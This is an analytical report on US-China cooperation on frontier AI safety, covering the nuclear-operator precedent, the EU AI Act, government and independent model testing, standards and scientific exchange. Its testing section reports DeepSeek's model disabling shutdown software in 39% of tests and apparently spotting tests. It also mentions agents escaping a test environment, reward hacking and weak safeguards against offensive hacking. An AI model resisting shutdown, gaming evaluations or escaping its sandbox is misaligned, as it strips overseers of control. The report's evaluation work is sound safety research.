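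The wider Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, which brought together leaders of 21 economies, produced even less on AI. China had been expected to push for regulation, but in their text the leaders only praised existing efforts to advance discussion of AI, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* reports that they also encouraged governments to tackle data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of new technologies. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his remarks there.

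The dialogue was to resume separately on 27 November. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the realistic short-term goal was for each side to explain which risks worried it and what it could do about them at home.

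### Whether companies have a seat

No public account of the dialogue mentions a formal seat for companies. A vice-premier and a Treasury secretary lead it, and Asia Society considers government agencies and technical institutes the likely participants. Nvidia's chief executive attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, but this gave developers no vote.

Companies could still take part indirectly, through the government bodies that test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate their advanced models. CAICT and the laboratories in the Chinese association have some comparable knowledge of Chinese models. Specialists from these bodies could compare test methods without asking developers to reveal secrets to each other.

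Neither country's specialists have much power. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI can't stop a release, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing evaluations. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries and the security services, and has not clearly assigned any of them to evaluate frontier risks.

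Wider international bodies do not give developers a shared forum either. Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai. It focuses on training and infrastructure for developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined, according to Graylin and colleagues. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same month, for all its members. Most non-government groups that sent comments ranked safety first, while governments put more weight on building their own AI capacity. Both bodies consist of states, and neither reviews what developers do.

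### The nuclear operators' precedent

Nuclear power companies did create a shared forum across a political divide. Soviet and Western operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl explosion. WANO does internationally much of what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does in the United States, including having operators inspect one another's plants. Almost every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant now belongs to WANO.

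The Chernobyl disaster happened partly because information was not passed on. In 1983 a test at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it, but no effective warning reached the operators at Chernobyl. The disaster also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, although Italy had no reactors of the Soviet type.

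Governments acted before nuclear operators did. By September 1986 they had negotiated a convention that requires states to warn each other of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, campaigned for a separate organisation of operators. The operators agreed to the idea in Paris in October 1987 and signed the charter in Moscow in May 1989. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning resembles the 1986 convention, so the lack of a forum for AI companies does not mean that the government talks have failed.

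WANO does most of the five jobs. It admits operators regardless of their country's politics and sets common performance standards. Members tell each other about faults and near misses. Teams of engineers from other companies visit a plant, watch the staff at work and give the operator a confidential report. The founders set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo so that Soviet plants could work mainly through an office in their own country.

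The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) makes little use of expulsion. It can't close a reactor, and expelling a dangerous operator would end inspections where they are most needed. It relies instead on pressure from other operators' chief executives. A joint AI forum could probably manage without expulsions too, if members valued its warnings and each country's regulator dealt with serious breaches.

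Membership in WANO does not guarantee safety. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima plant in 2011. WANO responded by reviewing plants more often and paying more attention to their design and emergency planning. Because the reviews are confidential, outsiders find it hard to tell how well they work.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. A nuclear power station near Leningrad could not take customers from one in the US state of Georgia, so an American engineer lost nothing by helping to make it safer. Anthropic and Moonshot sell to some of the same developers, so an improvement in one company's model can cost the other money.

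Nuclear operators could also share safety information without revealing most of their secrets. A report on a faulty pump contains very little that would help someone design a better reactor, and nothing about weapons. But an AI developer that explains how its model learned to find software flaws may help a competitor build the same ability. Some AI incidents are easier to share. For example, an account of how agents escaped from a badly isolated test environment would mostly help other developers isolate their own.

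Politics also helped. Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet Union, and the state owned the operators there, so one government decision could bring them all in. Today, Trump and Xi get on well, but the US government tightened its chip controls in the same week as their Shenzhen meeting. Most AI developers are also private companies, and each would have to be persuaded separately.

Frontier AI has also not had an accident comparable to Chernobyl. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed people throughout the industry, but it did not turn customers against AI in general. OpenAI's reported revenue was still rising two months later. Until an accident at one developer visibly costs the others money, each has less reason to pay for its competitors' safety.

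The Entity List is a smaller obstacle than it looks. China General Nuclear, a state-owned power company, has been on the list since 2019 but still belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) alongside American utilities. Governments that want a joint safety body can evidently let a listed company take part, at least when members are sharing information about operating existing plants.

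WANO's founders could also copy methods from INPO, which had been reviewing plants for almost a decade by 1989. American AI developers could create similar methods for others to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If they also agreed on what those evaluators check and how they report it, a Chinese developer could try the same procedure at home, with Chinese evaluators, before anyone had to decide who may join a common body.

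## How norms could spread without a shared forum

American and Chinese developers could adopt the same safety practices without joining the same body. A government elsewhere can make rules for both, outsiders can test their models, standards committees can give them common terms, and scientists can try to persuade them.

A norm can spread as wording, conduct or an obligation. Developers' wording is similar when their documents use the same terms, as the Seoul and AIIA texts do on red-teaming. Their conduct is similar when they do the same thing, such as testing every flagship model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. They have a mutual obligation when each company owes it to the others to run that test, and the others can complain or impose a penalty if it doesn't. Companies with similar wording can behave very differently, and a company that shares a practice but owes it to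 nobody can drop it at any time.

| Route | Who acts | What a developer has to do | What the route can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| European law | European Commission | Document its models, test the strongest ones and report serious incidents | Similar conduct, and a duty to the Commission but not to other developers |
| Outside testing | Government institutes and independent groups | Nothing, if the weights are public | Similar conduct, if developers respond to the results |
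| Shared terms and standards | Standards bodies and regulators | Nothing, until a law or contract refers to the standard | Similar wording, and mutual obligation only through a further agreement |
| Scientific exchange | Researchers | Nothing | Similar wording, and possibly similar conduct |

### European law

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and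 loss of control.

The Act partly exempts open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation, though it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used twice that many, so the full duties probably apply to the strongest Chinese open-weight models. The Act also covers models whose weights are uploaded to a public website, because its preamble counts a direct download as one way of putting a model on the market.

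A developer has other ways to avoid these duties. It could fail to give the Commission the required notice that a model has passed the threshold, and outsiders can only estimate how much computing a Chinese company used. It can also exclude the EU from the territory its licence covers, as Tencent did for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from 2024. Such a licence does not stop anyone in Europe from downloading the model.

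Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. None of these examples is a Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but lack an agreed way to show that they meet them.

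The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office. Several Chinese developers could easily fit that description. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

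Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, converts the €15 million to about 120 million yuan, roughly an eighth of what Z.ai earned in the first half of 2026. But a company with no offices or bank accounts in Europe may not pay. Gao adds that the office can require a provider to withdraw a model, though for an open-weight model this would end only the official downloads.

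Finding out about breaches is a more basic difficulty. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The EU is even less likely to hear about an accident at a developer that publishes nothing.

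The AI Office has opened two channels for reporting AI Act violations, which could help norms spread. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge, such as a developer's engineers and contractors, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A European start-up that uses Qwen could therefore complain about Alibaba, but OpenAI could not do so merely as a competitor.

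The EU AI Act can still give developers in the two countries some assurance about each other. A developer tests a model once for all markets, so a test it runs to comply with the Act also protects people in the United States and China. If OpenAI and DeepSeek both complied, each would know that the same regulator could check the other's work. So far there is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has changed its testing because of the Act.

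### Outside testing

A government can test a foreign model without its developer's help if the weights are public. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US testing centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of American models about six months older, and its cybersecurity ability matched that of models about four months older.

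GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models, and it was harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards, so competitors could learn more about these subjects from CAISI's tests than from Z.ai.

The British tests used a different design and produced a similar result for GLM-5.2. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then tried a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. The institute had measured gaps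 of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. On the same simulated attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. The network had no active defenders, so these scores overstate what K3 could do against a well-protected company.

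American developers gave the testers more help. CAISI tested the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and K3 mention no comparable help from Z.ai or Moonshot.

Different tests of the same model can also give different results. In April CAISI, the American centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, three months more than the British estimate from the short hacking tasks. Much of the difference may come from the subjects tested, since CAISI also covered mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning. But CAISI reported that the gap between the countries was widening, whereas an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have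 a political agenda.

Chinese developers have reason to be wary of how people use American test results. An article in Just Security cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 while arguing that the United States should take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". A company is less likely to help a foreign tester, or to treat its findings as advice, if others might use those findings to support sanctions against it.

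Testers within China can avoid some of that suspicion. Concordia AI, the safety organisation with an office in Beijing, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that applies the same benchmarks to models from 15 developers worldwide. It calculates a risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, based on each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the first report, from 2025, found that the highest index in each area had risen within a year, by between 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

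Results did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models kept low risk indices throughout, a finding that is more convincing from a group working in Beijing than it would be from an American government office. But xAI's Grok showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, and Tencent's Hunyuan showed one in biological risk. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier in several areas and then improved. Later updates listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describe better safeguards against misuse in early 2026 but no progress on loss of control, followed by indices several times higher by August.

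Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October without funding or special access from the company. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface. After a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour may differ.

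Outside tests can affect an open release only if the results are published before the weights. The British and American institutes published their K3 results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. That was fast, but they ran only some of their usual tests. Moonshot had no duty to wait for the results, and they gave it little reason to delay the release, since K3 was well behind the American models.

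Foreign governments may find it harder to test Chinese models independently as Chinese companies publish fewer weights. Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed, which protects the public from altered copies but also prevents foreign governments from running the model on their own servers. Their testers would need Alibaba's permission to do anything an ordinary customer can't.

It is hard to tell whether the tests have changed anyone's behaviour. Moonshot restricted the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro three months after the two governments reported that K3's safeguards did not stop offensive tasks. It may have been responding to the report, but China's draft export controls and the summer's attacks by American AI agents are at least as likely to be the reason. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including a blackmail scenario of the kind Anthropic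 made well known in 2025. DeepSeek may have trained the model to behave better in such situations, or the model may only have become better at spotting tests.

### Shared terms and technical standards

Test results from two countries are hard to compare if their testers mean different things by "high risk". At a session on cooperation during Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, speakers proposed a common list of incident types, a standard reporting form and agreed thresholds for responding, according to Graylin and colleagues. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs all three. The proposal borrows from private international law, which lets courts handle cross-border disputes without every country adopting the same laws.

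One precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies used agreed signals and kept their ships from interfering with each other. Neither navy had to trust the other's intentions, because each could see whether the other's ships gave the signals. AI developers can't see each other's training runs, so the precedent applies better to reporting incidents that have already affected outsiders than to promises about testing.

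In March 2026, TC260, China's main AI safety standards body, set up an AI safety working group that could take up this work. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, and one of its vice-chairs comes from CAICT. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and explore mutual recognition of test results between countries, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

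Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. This saves developers money and lets them keep their secrets in their own country. But companies may choose the more lenient laboratory, so each country needs to check some of the other's results. In a hypothetical example, one country's laboratory wrongly passes five dangerous models, and the other country retests a random fifth of all models. If every retest of a dangerous model reveals the problem, the chance of catching at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Retesting is easiest with open-weight models, because neither the developer nor its government has to agree to it.

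CAICT would first have to name the models it tests, so that foreign regulators could tell which result belonged to which product. In February it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, which brought its vocabulary closer to that of foreign testers. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

American and Chinese experts already work together on AI standards. Both countries belong to the AI committee run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee published a common vocabulary in 2022 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in 2023. Independent certifiers can audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in either country. But the standard covers responsibilities, procedures and risk assessment in general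 terms and doesn't limit what a model may be able to do, so a certified developer could still release a model that helps people make weapons.

TC260's announced priorities for 2026 have a similar gap. They include AI agent safety, protective software and security grading for AI applications, but no threshold for dangerous capabilities. Standards committees usually codify what companies already do, so they are poorly suited to deciding when a developer should stop.

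Foreign proposals will also do better if they address what Chinese officials already worry about. Graylin found that those officials still focus on controlling information, and he expects proposals about hackers and biological and chemical weapons to fare better than ones about AI escaping human control. His co-author Paul Triolo saw more interest in loss of control at the conference than a year earlier. Several people they met volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin recommends a shared vocabulary for incidents and a jointly recognised set of tests because both would make verification easier between governments that distrust each other.

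### Scientific exchange

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on thresholds before most companies did. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement on red lines that no AI system should cross. These included a system copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to create weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its makers.

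The 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI covers much of the same material. It deals with seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In each area, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. A developer whose model crosses the yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The institutions tested recent models that year and found all of them below the red lines.

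This framework includes a defined limit and a promise to stop, both of which are missing from the AIIA commitments. But no large Chinese developer appears to have adopted it. Shanghai AI Lab trains models itself, so it can apply the framework to its own work. Triolo sees little public evidence that the lab has any legal authority to demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release. The lab would also be judging its competitors, which might make them reluctant to share anything voluntarily.

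Scientific vocabulary has spread further than the framework. Chinese developers' technical papers discuss "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. In 2016 OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, published a well-known example involving a boat-racing game. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that the problem is an inevitable result of training a model hard on an imperfect goal. Companies that describe a fault the same way can learn from each other's published work, but none of them has to report accidents the fault causes.

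Researchers from both countries also meet regularly. Concordia AI's forum at the 2026 Shanghai conference brought together Bengio, Zhou, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan and others to discuss open weights, self-improving AI and global governance. Tsinghua held a separate forum on 18 July with more than 300 participants, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). After President Xi's speech at the conference, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

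Larger scientific projects extend this contact beyond conferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out a research agenda that includes assessing loss-of-control risk and building secure testing facilities. The United Nations has appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the US government has called an overreach. One of its two Chinese members is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who serves in a personal capacity, so his membership does not commit Alibaba to anything.

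Z.ai's early warnings about vulnerabilities and ByteDance's new safety department both came after the Shanghai forums, but neither company has publicly credited a scientific statement or the Shanghai framework. Scientists may still have had some influence, since the people who join a new safety department read the same research. The evidence does not show how much of either step was due to that influence rather than to government pressure or the American accidents.

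Government influence is easier to see in what Z.ai did next. It removed from its website a public list of vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3. The company now says it will publish future findings through state databases, Colville reports. He connects the change to Chinese rules on disclosing software flaws. If he is right, the rules led Z.ai to give up a public list that American companies and independent researchers could have used.

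Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Several also argued that American chip controls make safety worse, because companies short of computing power cut back on testing. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument, but thorough tests of large models do need a lot of computing power. Scientists who want these developers to adopt red lines may therefore have more success with Zhou's standards group than with the companies. If the group wrote the Shanghai framework's red lines into a national standard and a regulator made it compulsory, Chinese developers would have to test for the same dangers that several American companies have promised to test for.
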